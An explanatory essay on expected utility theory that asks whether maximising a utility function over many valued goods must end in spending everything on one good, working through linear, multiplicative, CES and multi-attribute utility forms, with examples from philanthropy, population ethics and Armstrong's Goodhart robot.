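# Can a utility maximiser value many different goods, or does one good take everything?

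## What a utility function is, and how the question arose

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. The agent gives every possible outcome a number, called its utility. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability, and the agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) describes this as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, that is, of how to pursue whatever ends one has. The theory does not specify what those ends must be, so an agent may care about pleasure, knowledge, its friends and one particular painting, all at once.

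Yet the agent ranks all of these by a single number, which raises a worry. Suppose one of the things it values yields far more utility per unit of resources than any of the others. Should the agent spend everything on that one thing? If so, anyone who starts with many values and takes expected utility seriously will end up serving just one, and which one will depend on what happens to require the fewest resources. Some people accept this conclusion and others think it rests on a mistake about what utility is, so the definition comes first.

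### Preferences over lotteries

A utility function assigns a number to each complete outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. A complete outcome includes every fact about the agent's situation that the agent cares about, so strictly speaking, utility belongs to a whole world that contains a painting, not to the painting itself. "The utility of the painting" is shorthand for the difference the painting makes to that world's utility, which may depend on what else the world contains.

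In the eighteenth century, Daniel Bernoulli attached utility to a person's wealth. According to EconPort's *Von Neumann-Morganstern Expected Utility Theory*, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern instead defined a utility function over lotteries in 1944, deriving it from assumptions about preferences. They wanted rigour, and their *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* traces the problems it treats to attempts to describe exactly how an individual tries to maximise utility. For them, a lottery is any list of outcomes with a probability for each. A 0.7 chance of a week by the sea and a 0.3 chance of staying at home is a lottery, and so is the certainty of staying at home.

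The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms are four conditions on an agent's preferences. Completeness means that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Offered a concert ticket or a museum pass, it may prefer either one or like them equally, but it can't consider them impossible to compare. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, whether a rational agent has to meet this condition depends on what one means by a preference. Transitivity means that an agent who likes tea at least as much as coffee, and coffee at least as much as water, also likes tea at least as much as water.

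The continuity axiom applies to any three outcomes ranked by preference, such as a week by the sea, a weekend by the sea and staying at home. It requires that there be some probability at which the agent is indifferent between the weekend for certain and a gamble that yields the week with that probability and home otherwise. That probability may be 0.7 for one agent and 0.95 for a more cautious one. The axiom excludes one way in which a good could take everything, which philosophers call lexical priority. If knowledge had lexical priority over pleasure, the agent would prefer any amount of knowledge to every amount of pleasure. It would give up a pleasant year for any chance of learning one new theorem, however small, but would keep the year if the chance were zero. No probability would make it indifferent, so it would violate continuity. An agent that obeys the axioms can therefore let one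 good dominate only at some finite rate of exchange.

The most important axiom is independence. Under this axiom, an agent that prefers an apple to an orange also prefers "heads an apple, tails a pear" to "heads an orange, tails a pear". Both gambles give the pear with the same probability, so it should not affect the choice. The agent never has an apple and a pear together, since the coin gives it one or the other. Independence therefore applies to outcomes that exclude each other and does not restrict how goods combine when the agent has them together. For example, someone can prefer jam to butter on an empty plate, but butter to jam when there is bread, without violating independence.

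### What the theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences meet all four conditions, there is a utility function such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher expected utility. In HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern*, the proof starts from preferences over lotteries, uses them to build a utility for each lottery, and then shows that this utility is the expectation of an underlying utility on outcomes.

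The seaside example shows how this works. We assign the week by the sea a utility of 1 and staying at home a utility of 0. The agent was indifferent between the weekend and a 0.7 chance of the week, so the weekend gets 0.7. Now consider a coin toss that gives the agent the weekend on heads and home on tails. By independence, the agent is indifferent between this coin toss and one that replaces the weekend with the 0.7 gamble. The second coin toss gives a 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 chance of the week, and home otherwise. Every lottery over these outcomes reduces in the same way to some chance of the best one, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, which here is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.35.

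The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. Any other two numbers would have worked, as long as the better outcome got the higher one, but once those two are chosen, all the other utilities are fixed. The utility function is therefore unique up to a positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying all utilities by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each gives a function that represents the same preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this with temperature, where multiplying a Celsius reading by 9/5 and adding 32 gives the same temperature in Fahrenheit.

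Suppose we multiply the utilities above by 100 and add 20. Home becomes 20, the weekend 90 and the week 120. The week's utility was about 1.43 times the weekend's, and is now about 1.33 times. Neither ratio means anything, just as 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10 degrees. But the ratio between differences in utility, which reflects which gambles the agent would take, stays the same. The step from home to the weekend was 0.7 and the step from the weekend to the week was 0.3. They are now 70 and 30, which is still a ratio of seven to three.

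A unit of utility has no size until someone picks two outcomes to anchor the scale. The entry *Utility, Von Neumann-Morgenstern* states that this kind of utility is cardinal (its differences carry information, not only its order) only in relation to lotteries. One way of stating the worry is that all units of utility are equally good, so a rational agent should get them wherever it can do so most easily. This makes utility sound like a substance present in paintings and friendships at different concentrations, but the theorem provides no such substance.

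Psychological realists hold that a utility function corresponds to something real, such as the strength of a desire or how good an outcome seems to the agent, while formalists treat it as a convenient way to represent preferences. A realist can say that an agent literally desires one outcome more strongly than another. Even so, the agent desires the outcome as a whole, and the strength of that desire need not be a sum of separate amounts for the painting and the friends. Neither view settles what utility a hunter-gatherer should give to the opera on first hearing of it.

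So the talk of interchangeable units is a bad reason to expect an agent to spend everything on one good, though there may be better reasons.

### Linear in probabilities, linear in quantities

A good is anything the agent values for its own sake. The marginal utility of a good is the utility that one more unit of it adds, given what there already is. An agent with a limited budget usually does best to spend its next pound on the good with the highest marginal utility per pound. Where it should spend the pound after that depends on whether spending the first one changes the marginal utilities.

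Suppose each unit of a good adds the same utility however much there is of it or of anything else, as when an agent awards the world a fixed number of points for every pleasure, every kitten and every piece of mathematics. Such a utility function is linear in quantities. If prices also stay fixed, the good that adds the most utility per pound does so for every pound spent. The best plan therefore spends all, or nearly all, resources on one good, a result this report calls "collapse". A thing is fungible if another of the same kind or of equal value can replace it without loss, as is true of a banknote but not of a letter from a dead parent. Linearity makes goods fungible in a strong sense, because enough of any one good makes up for the loss of any other, at a rate that never changes.

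Expected utility is always linear in the probabilities of the outcomes. *Utility theory*, a chapter of Maschler, Solan and Zamir's game theory textbook, identifies this as the main feature of von Neumann–Morgenstern utility. If a lottery gives outcome A with probability p and outcome B otherwise, its expected utility is p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(B), so each extra percentage point of probability on A changes the total by the same amount. None of the axioms implies the separate claim that each extra unit of a good also changes the total by the same amount, though the two claims are easy to confuse.

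Suppose an agent collects paintings, and its utility from owning n of them is the square root of n. No paintings give 0, one gives 1, and four give 2. A fifty-fifty gamble between four paintings and none has an expected utility of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0 = 1, the same as owning one painting for certain, although the gamble yields two paintings on average. Raising the chance of four paintings from a half to certainty doubles expected utility from 1 to 2, because expected utility is linear in probabilities. But utility is not linear in paintings here, since owning four gives only twice the utility of owning one. The agent obeys all four axioms, even though its marginal utility falls with each painting it adds.

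Choosing a different scale can't remove the curve, because the only permitted changes of scale are multiplying by a positive number and adding a constant, and both leave a curve curved. The square root reflects the agent's preference for two paintings for certain over a gamble that yields two on average.

Curvature alone does not guarantee that the agent will buy more than one good. Suppose the agent also collects prints, and its utility is the square root of the total number of paintings and prints. Marginal utility now diminishes for both, but a print always adds as much utility as a painting would, so if prints cost half as much, the agent buys only prints. An agent whose utility is linear in quantities spends everything on one good whenever that good offers the best return for its cost, and an agent whose utility is not linear may or may not. The outcome depends on whether spending on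 one good makes the others relatively more worth having, and the axioms leave that entirely to the agent's preferences.

### Complex values and four answers

The question matters because many people believe that humans value many things and that these values do not reduce to a few simple rules, a thesis known as the complexity of value. The philosopher William Frankena compiled a list of things that people seem to value for their own sake, including life, health, pleasure, knowledge, beauty, friendship, freedom, adventure and a good reputation. There is no obvious way to derive most of the entries from the rest. In *Fake Utility Functions*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) argued that we should no more expect to compress human morality into a simple utility function than to compress a large computer file into ten bits. He was interested in the goals one might give to a machine. *Intelligence Explosion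 and Machine Ethics* addresses the same subject, and draws on thought experiments from moral philosophy and on the psychology of motivation to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. It is doubtful that humans have a utility function at all. *Utility Functions*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum where much of this discussion took place, says that human drives are not coherent enough, and that even enthusiasts struggle to work out what their own utility function would be.

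The thesis is strictly about how long a description of our values has to be, not about what the world would look like once somebody had maximised them. Putting the two ideas together raised the question of whether an agent that maximises expected utility acts differently if its list of values is long.

There are four main answers. The most pessimistic is that maximising ends in a single good, because one value will yield the most utility per unit of resources and the agent has no consistent reason to use resources on anything else. Defenders of expected utility reply that a utility function ranks whole outcomes, and can rank a world with many goods above a world with a vast amount of one. Others focus on the scale of the resources and hold that only values which grow with resources shape the outcome, so complex values can still lead to a simple future, as Wei Dai argued in *Complexity of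 Value ≠ Complexity of Outcome*. Some philosophers deny that one number can rank all outcomes, because some goods share no common scale.

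## The case that maximising ends in a single good

The pessimistic answer starts from a short piece of arithmetic that nobody disputes. People disagree about how often its assumptions hold.

### The linear budget

Suppose an agent cares about pleasure, kittens and mathematics, and has this utility function:

utility = 100 × pleasure + 50 × kittens + 25 × mathematics

A unit of pleasure costs $10 and gives the agent 100 units of utility, a kitten costs $1 and gives 50, and a piece of mathematics costs $20 and gives 25. A dollar therefore buys 10 units of utility if spent on pleasure, 50 if spent on kittens and 1.25 if spent on mathematics. With $1,000, the agent can get 10,000 units of utility from pleasure alone, 50,000 from kittens alone or 1,250 from mathematics alone. Splitting the money equally among the three yields about 20,400. The agent can improve on that split by giving up one unit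 of pleasure, which loses 100 units of utility but frees $10 to buy ten kittens worth 500. It can keep making such trades until it has only kittens.

In general, let each unit of good i add aᵢ to utility and cost pᵢ. An agent that spends sᵢ dollars on good i gets sᵢ/pᵢ units of it, so its total utility is the sum of (aᵢ/pᵢ) × sᵢ over all the goods. Let r be the largest of the ratios aᵢ/pᵢ. Replacing every ratio in the sum with r cannot lower the total, so utility is at most r times the budget. Spending the whole budget on the good with ratio r reaches that limit, and spending any of it on a good with a lower ratio falls short. The agent therefore does best by buying only one good, unless two goods tie for the highest ratio, in which case any split between them is equally good.

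A large change in a good's weight can leave the agent's purchases unchanged. Pleasure already has twice the weight of a kitten, and the agent could raise that weight from 100 to 499 and still buy only kittens, since they would give slightly more utility per dollar. But once a weight or a price crosses the threshold, the agent switches entirely from one good to the other. If kittens cost $4.90 each, it buys 204 of them, worth 10,200. At $5.10 it could afford only 196, worth 9,800, so it buys 100 pleasures instead, worth 10,000. The twenty-cent rise removes every kitten from the plan but lowers the agent's utility by only 2 per cent.

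Fixed prices matter as much as fixed weights. If the agent's own purchases pushed up the price of kittens, the agent would stop buying them when the price reached $5 and buy pleasure instead. This effect is negligible for a pet shop customer but not for an agent trying to buy most of the world's kittens.

### One arrangement, repeated

Few people would describe their values with a formula like the one above. The more serious case for collapse starts from the ethical idea that a happy life in one galaxy is worth no less because there are happy lives in another. The philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill develop the consequences of this idea in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025). They ask how hard it would be to reach a future with most of the value that humanity could achieve, and measure value by gambles, as von Neumann and Morgenstern did.

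Their argument concerns moral views on which the most value one can achieve grows in proportion to the resources one has. They say such views are separable at large enough scales. This means that if we divide the world into parcels of resources across space and time, each parcel contributes to the total value independently of what the others contain. If the parcels are all alike, the best use of one is also the best use of every other. So the best possible future contains the most efficient arrangement of resources, copied as many times as will fit.

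Moorhouse and MacAskill leave open what the arrangement would be. It might be a planet whose history lasts for an epoch, or a brief experience of bliss running on a computer the size of a sugar cube. They think a tie between two arrangements is possible but unlikely. The argument also depends on something like the fixed prices in the kitten example. Moorhouse and MacAskill grant in a note to *No Easy Eutopia* that specialisation and trade might let a civilisation with twice the resources produce more than twice the value, but they assume this effect disappears at very large scales.

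How much of the pessimistic conclusion follows depends on the scale at which separability begins. If each parcel is a planet, the best arrangement may contain paintings, friendships, kittens and mathematics, all of which may be worth more together than apart. The future would then hold many goods, and the same ones on every planet. Separability between planets only prevents the agent from caring whether the planets differ. If the parcels are the size of sugar cubes, much less can fit into each one, and a future made of identical moments of bliss looks like full collapse. The linear formula is the extreme case, in which each kitten is its own parcel. The ethical idea about distant galaxies supports separability only at a large scale. It gives no reason to think that the value of a painting is independent of whether anyone is there to look at it.

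Someone who wants the planets to differ can reject separability at every scale. There is some evidence that rejecting it changes less than one would think, at least in population ethics, the study of how to rank populations that differ in size and welfare. *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds* (Tarsney and Thomas, 2020) shows that many theories that violate separability give nearly the same advice as some separable theory when there is a large enough background population that our choices don't affect.

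Average utilitarianism, which ranks populations by average welfare, is the easiest case to work out. Suppose N people exist whatever we do, with average welfare a, and we can add m people with welfare w. The average changes by m(w − a)/(N + m). If N is vastly larger than m, this is almost exactly m(w − a)/N, so each new person changes the average by almost the same amount, however many others we add. Tarsney and Thomas argue that real background populations may be large enough for this to matter in practice. But the theories they name are about welfare and its distribution, so someone who values variety among planets would need a separate argument to stop valuing it.

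### How far ahead the best use is

A strict maximiser puts all its resources into the best use, however small the advantage over the second best. But if the second-best use were 99 per cent as good, an agent that divided its resources equally between the two would lose only half a per cent of the achievable value, so even a slight preference for variety would lead it to keep both. If the best use is a thousand times better than the next, any resources given to the second-best use lose nearly all the value they could have produced.

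Moorhouse and MacAskill think the differences are large. They suggest that value per unit of cost probably has a fat-tailed distribution, in which extreme cases are common enough for a few to account for much of the total. Wealth, city sizes and citations of scientific papers follow this pattern, as does the cost-effectiveness of health programmes in poor countries. The health programmes are the closest parallel because they are compared by benefit per dollar. The other examples show that fat tails are common, but quantities such as a city's population don't measure how good something is.

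Moorhouse and MacAskill also appeal to experience. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love, and Dostoevsky said something similar about the seconds before an epileptic seizure. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that either man would have gone through with the trade. They give more systematic evidence from a survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in which over half of the respondents said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If the answers are accurate, they suggest that intensity doesn't follow a thin-tailed distribution, in which the top two of many cases lie close together, as the heights of the two tallest people in a town do. But the respondents had to put a ratio on two remembered feelings, and it's unclear what a person means by calling one feeling twice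 as intense as another. We also can't infer from an experience's intensity how many resources it would take to produce.

Two further reasons are more mathematical. First, if the value of an arrangement is the product of its performance on many dimensions, a few arrangements that do well on all of them will be far better than the rest. This is plausible, but it suggests that the winning arrangement is rich in many goods, contrary to what the pessimist expects. The second reason is uncertainty. Suppose an agent is 90 per cent confident that the distribution is thin-tailed and 10 per cent confident that it is fat-tailed. Far enough out, the thin-tailed distribution contributes almost nothing, so the combined distribution has a tail one tenth as heavy as the fat one, which is still fat. This reasoning is sound, and it gives an agent that can't exclude fat tails a reason to take them into account,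 but it isn't evidence that value has them.

Together, these reasons make it likely that most uses of resources fall far short of the best, but they don't show that no other use comes close to it. There are so many possible arrangements that even a tiny fraction of them could include countless different ones within a per cent or so of the best. An agent could then have a great deal of variety by giving up a little value, though a strict maximiser would refuse to give up even that.

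### Why a small donor should pick one charity

The arguments so far assume that value is linear at some scale. The economist Steven Landsburg reached a similar conclusion without that assumption in *Giving your all* (1997). He argued that people who give to charity because they care about the recipients should give only to the cause they consider most worthy.

Suppose someone plans to give $100 to CARE, which fights poverty, and then $100 to the American Cancer Society. If she had heard beforehand that a stranger had given CARE $100, she would still have chosen CARE first, since $100 makes no visible difference to world poverty. Her own first gift leaves CARE in the same position as the stranger's would have. So if CARE was the better choice for her first $100, it is also the better choice for her second.

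The argument works even if every dollar a charity receives makes the next one less useful. Suppose a food charity has $400 million, a cancer charity has $500 million, and a donor's utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the two amounts. An extra dollar is then worth 1/400 million at the food charity and 1/500 million at the cancer charity. Giving $1,000 to the food charity lowers the value of the next dollar there by about one part in 400,000, so food remains the better choice. The next dollar would be equally valuable at both charities only after the donor had given $100 million to food, so anyone with less than that should give it all to food. Someone with $300 million should give $200 million to food and $100 million to cancer, which would bring each charity to $600 million.

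*The one charity theorem*, an informal proof published online, states the general version. If utility depends smoothly on what each charity receives, then for small gifts, each dollar to a given charity adds a roughly constant amount of utility. This is the kitten budget with every price equal to one dollar. The proof requires utility to be smooth and the gifts to be small. A donor might rightly split her money if two charities were each just short of a sum needed to reach some goal, though she would have to know quite precisely how far short each one was. EA Forum's *Philanthropic diversification*, a reference page for the effective altruism movement, notes that very large gifts, or gifts to very small charities, can use up the best opportunities.

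Felix Salmon, in *On giving to charity*, objected that Landsburg treats the total a person gives as fixed, and said that nobody he knows gives this way. Someone moved by two appeals may well give more than someone who has resolved to support only one cause. This is a fair point about how people behave, and advice to concentrate could do harm if it makes people give less. But it doesn't affect the argument about how to divide a given sum, because a person willing to give $150 would still do most good by sending all of it to the better charity. Others give partly to feel good about themselves. According to a passage on Econlib (2008), they feel good only because they believe the gift improves the world, so they still have to ask where it does most good. But if a donor gets satisfaction from the number of charities on her list, Landsburg's conclusion doesn't apply to her.

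Landsburg's argument is probably the strongest one for concentrating resources, but it supports less than the pessimist needs. It holds because one donor gives too little to change which charity is the better choice. If thousands of donors follow his advice, the food charity eventually loses its lead and later donors choose cancer, so donors who each support one charity together fund many. An agent that controlled all the money would be in the position of the donor with $300 million. Likewise, nobody applies the argument to lunch, because eating one sandwich makes a second worth much less.

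### Uncertainty about one's own values

Under expected utility theory, an agent that is unsure what it values has no reason to hedge by giving something to each candidate. Suppose the agent in the kitten example thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that a kitten is worth 50 and a 70 per cent chance that it is worth nothing. The expected value of a kitten is 15, and at $1 each kittens still beat pleasure, which gives 10 per dollar, so the agent buys only kittens. If the chance that a kitten is worth 50 falls to 15 per cent, the expected value is 7.5 and the agent buys only pleasures. Averaging several linear utility functions gives another linear utility function, so uncertainty can change which good the agent buys but can't by itself make it buy two. If the agent expects to learn more, it may do better to save its money until it does, but that is different from dividing it between goods.

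Stuart Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) illustrates this with a robot in a short row of squares. Each turn, the robot can move one square left or right, or stay where it is. It believes there is a 50.1 per cent chance that it earns a reward of 1 for each turn it spends in the left square, and a 49.9 per cent chance that it earns this in the right square instead. It will never find out which is true. Its best plan is to go left and stay there for ever.

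Armstrong points out that someone who cared only about the right square could have agreed to this policy in advance, even though it seems unfair that the square gets no time because of a difference of 0.2 percentage points. If she thought the two squares equally likely to be favoured, the policy would give her an even chance of all the robot's time. If the robot moved back and forth instead, she would be certain to get less than half of it, because the robot would waste turns crossing the middle.

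The result changes when returns diminish, even slightly. Armstrong supposes that after n turns in a square, the next turn there yields 1/(log(n) + 1) instead of 1. With natural logarithms, the reward after a million turns is still about a fifteenth of the original. He also makes the robot discount later rewards a little, so that it can't postpone a visit forever without loss. He finds that under the best policy, the robot now visits both squares infinitely often, whatever positive probabilities it gives them. The reward in its current square keeps falling towards zero while the reward in the other stays the same, so moving eventually becomes worthwhile.

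A robot that visits both squares infinitely often may still visit one of them very rarely. If it were 99 per cent sure of the left square, then on Armstrong's formula the expected reward there would not fall below that of a first visit to the right until log(n) reached 98. That takes more than 10⁴² turns, so a robot with any realistic lifespan would never go right. If the probabilities were 50.1 and 49.9 per cent, it would start sharing its time between the squares almost at once. Diminishing returns keep the robot from settling permanently on one square in this example, but how much variety they preserve in practice depends on how fast the returns diminish and how unequal the starting points are.

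Linear rewards don't always push the robot to an extreme either. Armstrong adds a square that yields 0.7 if the first hypothesis is true and 0.5 if the second is. That square's expected reward is about 0.6, against 0.501 for the left square, so the robot goes there and serves both hypotheses. A commenter on *When Goodharting is optimal* relates the general pattern to the shape of the frontier, the set of outcomes in which one value can't gain unless another loses. If the frontier is straight or curves inwards, the best plan is at one end, and a small change in the weights can move it to the other, as it did when kittens went from $4.90 to $5.10. If it bulges outwards, the best plan is usually in between.

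### Firms that make one thing

Some people who expect a maximiser's values to collapse into one good cite companies as evidence. A company maximises profit more consistently than any person maximises anything, and most companies make one product or a narrow range of products. If consistent maximising narrows what a company makes, one might expect it to narrow what a person values too.

The usual reply is that companies trade what they make. A firm that produces only screws does so because it makes screws well, and it uses the revenue to buy steel, electricity and accountancy. Its owners spend the profits on holidays and school fees. Specialising lets them have more of everything they want than if the firm tried to make it all, so what a firm produces is poor evidence of what anyone involved in it values. The analogy also assumes its conclusion. A firm that maximises profit has a single goal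 from the start, so its behaviour can't show what happens to an agent that starts with many.

Trade also requires someone to trade with. An agent that controlled all resources would have to produce everything it wanted. If it wanted both kittens and mathematics but produced only kittens, it would have nobody to buy mathematics from.

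## The case that a utility function can value many goods at once

Defenders of expected utility accept the arithmetic of the kitten budget but reject the formula it starts from. A utility function ranks complete outcomes, so the utility an extra kitten adds can depend on how many kittens there already are and on what else the world contains. An agent might assign a utility of 0 to a world with many left shoes and no right ones, or the reverse, and 1 to a world with plenty of both. These preferences satisfy all four axioms, and the agent would not give up all its right shoes for any number of left ones.

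Some defenders add that linear functions are a tiny fraction of all possible utility functions, so anyone who doubts that their own is linear is probably right. This argument is weak because people don't get their preferences by drawing at random from the space of functions, and they might tend towards linear ones however rare those are. Many people do seem to have linear preferences for some goods, since they think saving one more life matters just as much when a million others are already safe. A more useful approach is to take particular nonlinear functions, work out what an agent with each would buy, and ask whether anyone has preferences like that.

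### Multiplying instead of adding

Suppose the agent with $1,000 still cares about pleasure, kittens and mathematics, at the same prices of $10, $1 and $20, but now has this utility function:

utility = pleasure³ × kittens² × mathematics

If the maximiser spends everything on kittens, it has a thousand kittens and none of the other two goods, so its utility is 0. Any plan that includes some of each good is better.

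If the agent already spends s dollars on a good, another dollar increases the quantity it has by the fraction 1/s, whatever the price. Because of the exponents, a 1 per cent increase in quantity raises utility by about 3 per cent for pleasure, about 2 per cent for kittens and 1 per cent for mathematics. An extra dollar therefore raises utility by a fraction of 3/s if spent on pleasure, 2/s on kittens and 1/s on mathematics, where s is the current spending on that good. The best plan makes these three fractions equal, so the agent divides its spending in the ratio 3 : 2 : 1. It spends half its budget on pleasure, a third on kittens and a sixth on mathematics, and gets 50 pleasures, about 333 kittens and about 8 pieces of mathematics.

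Prices affect how much of each good the agent gets but not how it divides its money. If kittens cost $2, it would still spend $333 on them and get 167. When the price rises from $4.90 to $5.10, the linear agent stops buying kittens, while this agent buys 65 instead of 68.

An agent like this may still spend all its money on one good for a while, so its next purchase is poor evidence of how many things it values. If it already has 100 kittens and only two pieces of mathematics, another kitten raises its utility by about 2 per cent and another piece of mathematics raises it by 50 per cent. Mathematics is then the better purchase even at twenty times the price of a kitten. Similarly, a mayor whose village has dozens of films and hundreds of starving people should spend the next grant on food, even if she also values films.

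The formula also makes the agent reckless with gambles. Doubling the budget doubles all three purchases, which multiplies utility by 2³ × 2² × 2 = 64. The agent would therefore exchange its $1,000 for a 2 per cent chance of $2,000 and a 98 per cent chance of nothing, since 0.02 × 64 is more than 1. Hardly anyone would accept this gamble, but we can remove the recklessness by taking the sixth root of the formula, which changes the exponents to 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. The new function ranks every combination of goods in the same order, so the agent buys exactly the same things. Its utility now only doubles when its budget doubles, so it would want at least an even chance of the $2,000.

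The sixth-root version is also relevant to the argument that the best future repeats one arrangement of resources as often as it will fit. The most value the agent can achieve grows in proportion to its resources, as that argument requires, but the agent always buys all three goods, and the arrangement it repeats is a mixture of them. So value can be linear in resources without being linear in the quantity of any good.

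### How readily one good replaces another

An agent has no obligation to multiply, any more than it has to add. Economists use a family of functions that includes both, and the family makes it possible to say how far an agent is from collapse. For quantities x₁, x₂ and so on, with weights a₁, a₂ and so on, the function is

utility = (a₁x₁^ρ + a₂x₂^ρ + …)^(1/ρ)

The number ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ, through the formula ρ = 1 − 1/σ. The elasticity measures how readily one good makes up for another. If the price of one good rises by 1 per cent relative to another, the agent buys about σ per cent less of it relative to the other. The name "constant elasticity of substitution" comes from σ being the same whatever the agent already has.

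At the best plan, the last dollar adds equally to utility wherever the agent spends it. For this family, that means aᵢxᵢ^(−1/σ)/pᵢ must be the same for every good, so the quantity of each good is proportional to (aᵢ/pᵢ)^σ. Multiplying by the price gives the share of the budget:

share of good i is proportional to aᵢ^σ × pᵢ^(1−σ)

When σ is 1, the price term disappears and each good gets a share proportional to its weight. This case is the product form, which the family approaches as σ approaches 1. The table shows what an agent buys with $1,000 if it weights two goods equally and they cost $10 and $1.

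| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Share of budget for the dear good | Units of the dear good | Units of the cheap good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching 0 | 91% | 91 | 91 |
| 0.5 | 76% | 76 | 240 |
| 1 | 50% | 50 | 500 |
| 2 | 9% | 9 | 909 |
| 5 | 0.01% | 0.01 | 1,000 |
| Approaching infinity | 0% | 0 | 1,000 |

As the elasticity of substitution σ grows, spending concentrates on the good with the highest weight per dollar, even if its advantage is slight. This happens because the ratio of spending on two goods depends on the ratio of their weights per dollar, raised to the power σ. In the limit, that good takes the whole budget, the utility function becomes a plain weighted sum, and the goods are perfect substitutes.

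The minimum function is at the other limit, and it sets an outcome's utility equal to the quantity of its scarcest good. Shoes are the usual example, since a tenth left shoe is useless to someone with nine right ones. If the agent's utility were the smallest of its quantities of pleasure, kittens and mathematics, it would buy equal numbers of all three. One of each costs $31, so it could afford about 32 sets. It would spend $645 on mathematics, $323 on pleasure and only $32 on kittens. It would spend the least on kittens because they are the cheapest, which is also why the linear agent bought only kittens.

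Few people's values are that rigid. Someone with little knowledge and many friends usually still welcomes another friend. Using a single σ for all goods is also a simplification, since two brands of tea substitute for each other far more readily than food and friendship do.

An agent in this family can avoid strict collapse and still come very close to it. Suppose technology makes one good a thousand times cheaper than another, and the agent weights them equally. The expensive good gets about 0.1 per cent of the budget at σ = 2, about 3 per cent at σ = 1.5, half at σ = 1, and 97 per cent at σ = 0.5. As a good becomes cheaper, the agent spends a larger share of its budget on it if σ is above 1 and a smaller share if σ is below 1. The defender therefore needs more than diminishing marginal utility, which is also present at σ = 2. If cost differences are as large as the pessimist expects, an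 agent will keep spending substantial amounts on every good only if its elasticity, σ, is near or below 1 for those goods.

### Measuring preferences over many goods

So far we have started with a formula and derived preferences from it. For a real person, we have to start with the preferences and work out the formula, but nobody can state a preference between every pair of possible worlds. *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*, by the decision analysts Keeney and Raiffa, describes how someone with several conflicting aims can question himself systematically about the trade-offs. Their approach, multi-attribute utility theory, breaks a utility function over many goods into one function for each good and a rule for combining them. In this theory, an attribute is a measured aspect of an outcome.

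Abdellaoui and Gonzales (2013), in *Multiattribute Utility Theory*, use the example of buying a computer to explain why it helps to break a utility function into parts. Two machines that differ only in brand are easy to compare. If they also differ in processor, disk, screen, memory and price, the comparison becomes very hard. With a suitable breakdown, the analyst can ask the buyer only about easy comparisons and calculate the rest.

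The breakdown is legitimate only if the person's preferences meet certain conditions, the most important of which is utility independence. Keeney (1975), in *Multiattribute Utility Analysis*, defines one attribute as utility independent of the others if preferences between gambles over that attribute stay the same whatever levels the others are fixed at. He tested this on the nurse who ordered blood for the Cambridge Hospital in Massachusetts. She had to balance shortage, when a doctor asks for blood that the hospital doesn't have, against waste, when blood passes its legal lifetime of 21 days. Suppose she would accept a guaranteed 5 per cent shortage to avoid a coin toss between no shortage and 12 per cent. Utility independence requires her to make the same choice whether the hospital is throwing away a little blood or a lot. Keeney found that her preferences met the condition for both attributes.

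With two attributes, this condition is enough to fix the form of the utility function. Let u₁ be the person's utility for the first attribute alone, scaled so that the worst level is 0 and the best is 1, and let u₂ be the same for the second. If preferences between gambles over the first attribute never change, then at each level of the second, overall utility must be u₁ multiplied by some positive number, plus a constant, because those are the only changes of scale that leave preferences over gambles as they were. The same holds with the attributes reversed. Overall utility can therefore contain only a constant, a multiple of u₁, a multiple of u₂ and a multiple of u₁ × u₂. If the worst outcome on both attributes has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, the function must be

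u = k₁u₁ + k₂u₂ + (1 − k₁ − k₂) × u₁ × u₂

Here k₁ is the utility of having the best level of the first attribute and the worst level of the second. If the person is indifferent between that outcome and a gamble with a 30 per cent chance of the best of both and a 70 per cent chance of the worst of both, k₁ is 0.3.

The last term represents how the two goods interact. If k₁ and k₂ are both 0.3, its coefficient is 0.4, and the goods are worth more together than the sum of their separate values. If both are 0.7, the coefficient is −0.4, and having one good makes the other less important. If k₁ and k₂ add up to 1, the last term is zero and the function is additive.

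Once the analyst has confirmed utility independence, a single choice between two coin tosses shows whether the utility function is additive. The first toss gives the best of both attributes on heads and the worst of both on tails. The second gives the best of the first attribute with the worst of the second on heads, and the reverse on tails. Both tosses offer the same chance of the best level on each attribute, so someone who values the attributes additively is indifferent between them. The first toss has an expected utility of 0.5 and the second (k₁ + k₂)/2, so the two are equal exactly when k₁ and k₂ sum to 1. If both constants are 0.3, the second toss has an expected utility of 0.3, and the person prefers the all-or-nothing first toss. If both are 0.7, the second toss has an expected utility of 0.7, and she prefers it because she is sure to get the best level of one attribute.

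An additive utility function need not be linear. An agent whose utility is √pleasure + √kittens has an additive utility function, so it is indifferent between the two tosses. Yet it buys some of each good, because each extra unit of a good adds less utility than the last. For one good to take everything, utility must be both additive and linear in each good.

The product and additive forms can describe the same purchases because, as Abdellaoui and Gonzales note, taking logarithms turns a product into a sum. An agent that maximises the product of its goods buys the same things as one that maximises the sum of their logarithms, whenever they know what they will get. But the first prefers the all-or-nothing toss and the second is indifferent, provided the worst levels are above zero. So we can't tell from someone's purchases alone whether their goods reinforce each other or merely have diminishing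 returns, though either is enough to stop one good from taking everything.

For three or more attributes, the general multiplicative form is

1 + k × u = (1 + k × k₁ × u₁) × (1 + k × k₂ × u₂) × …

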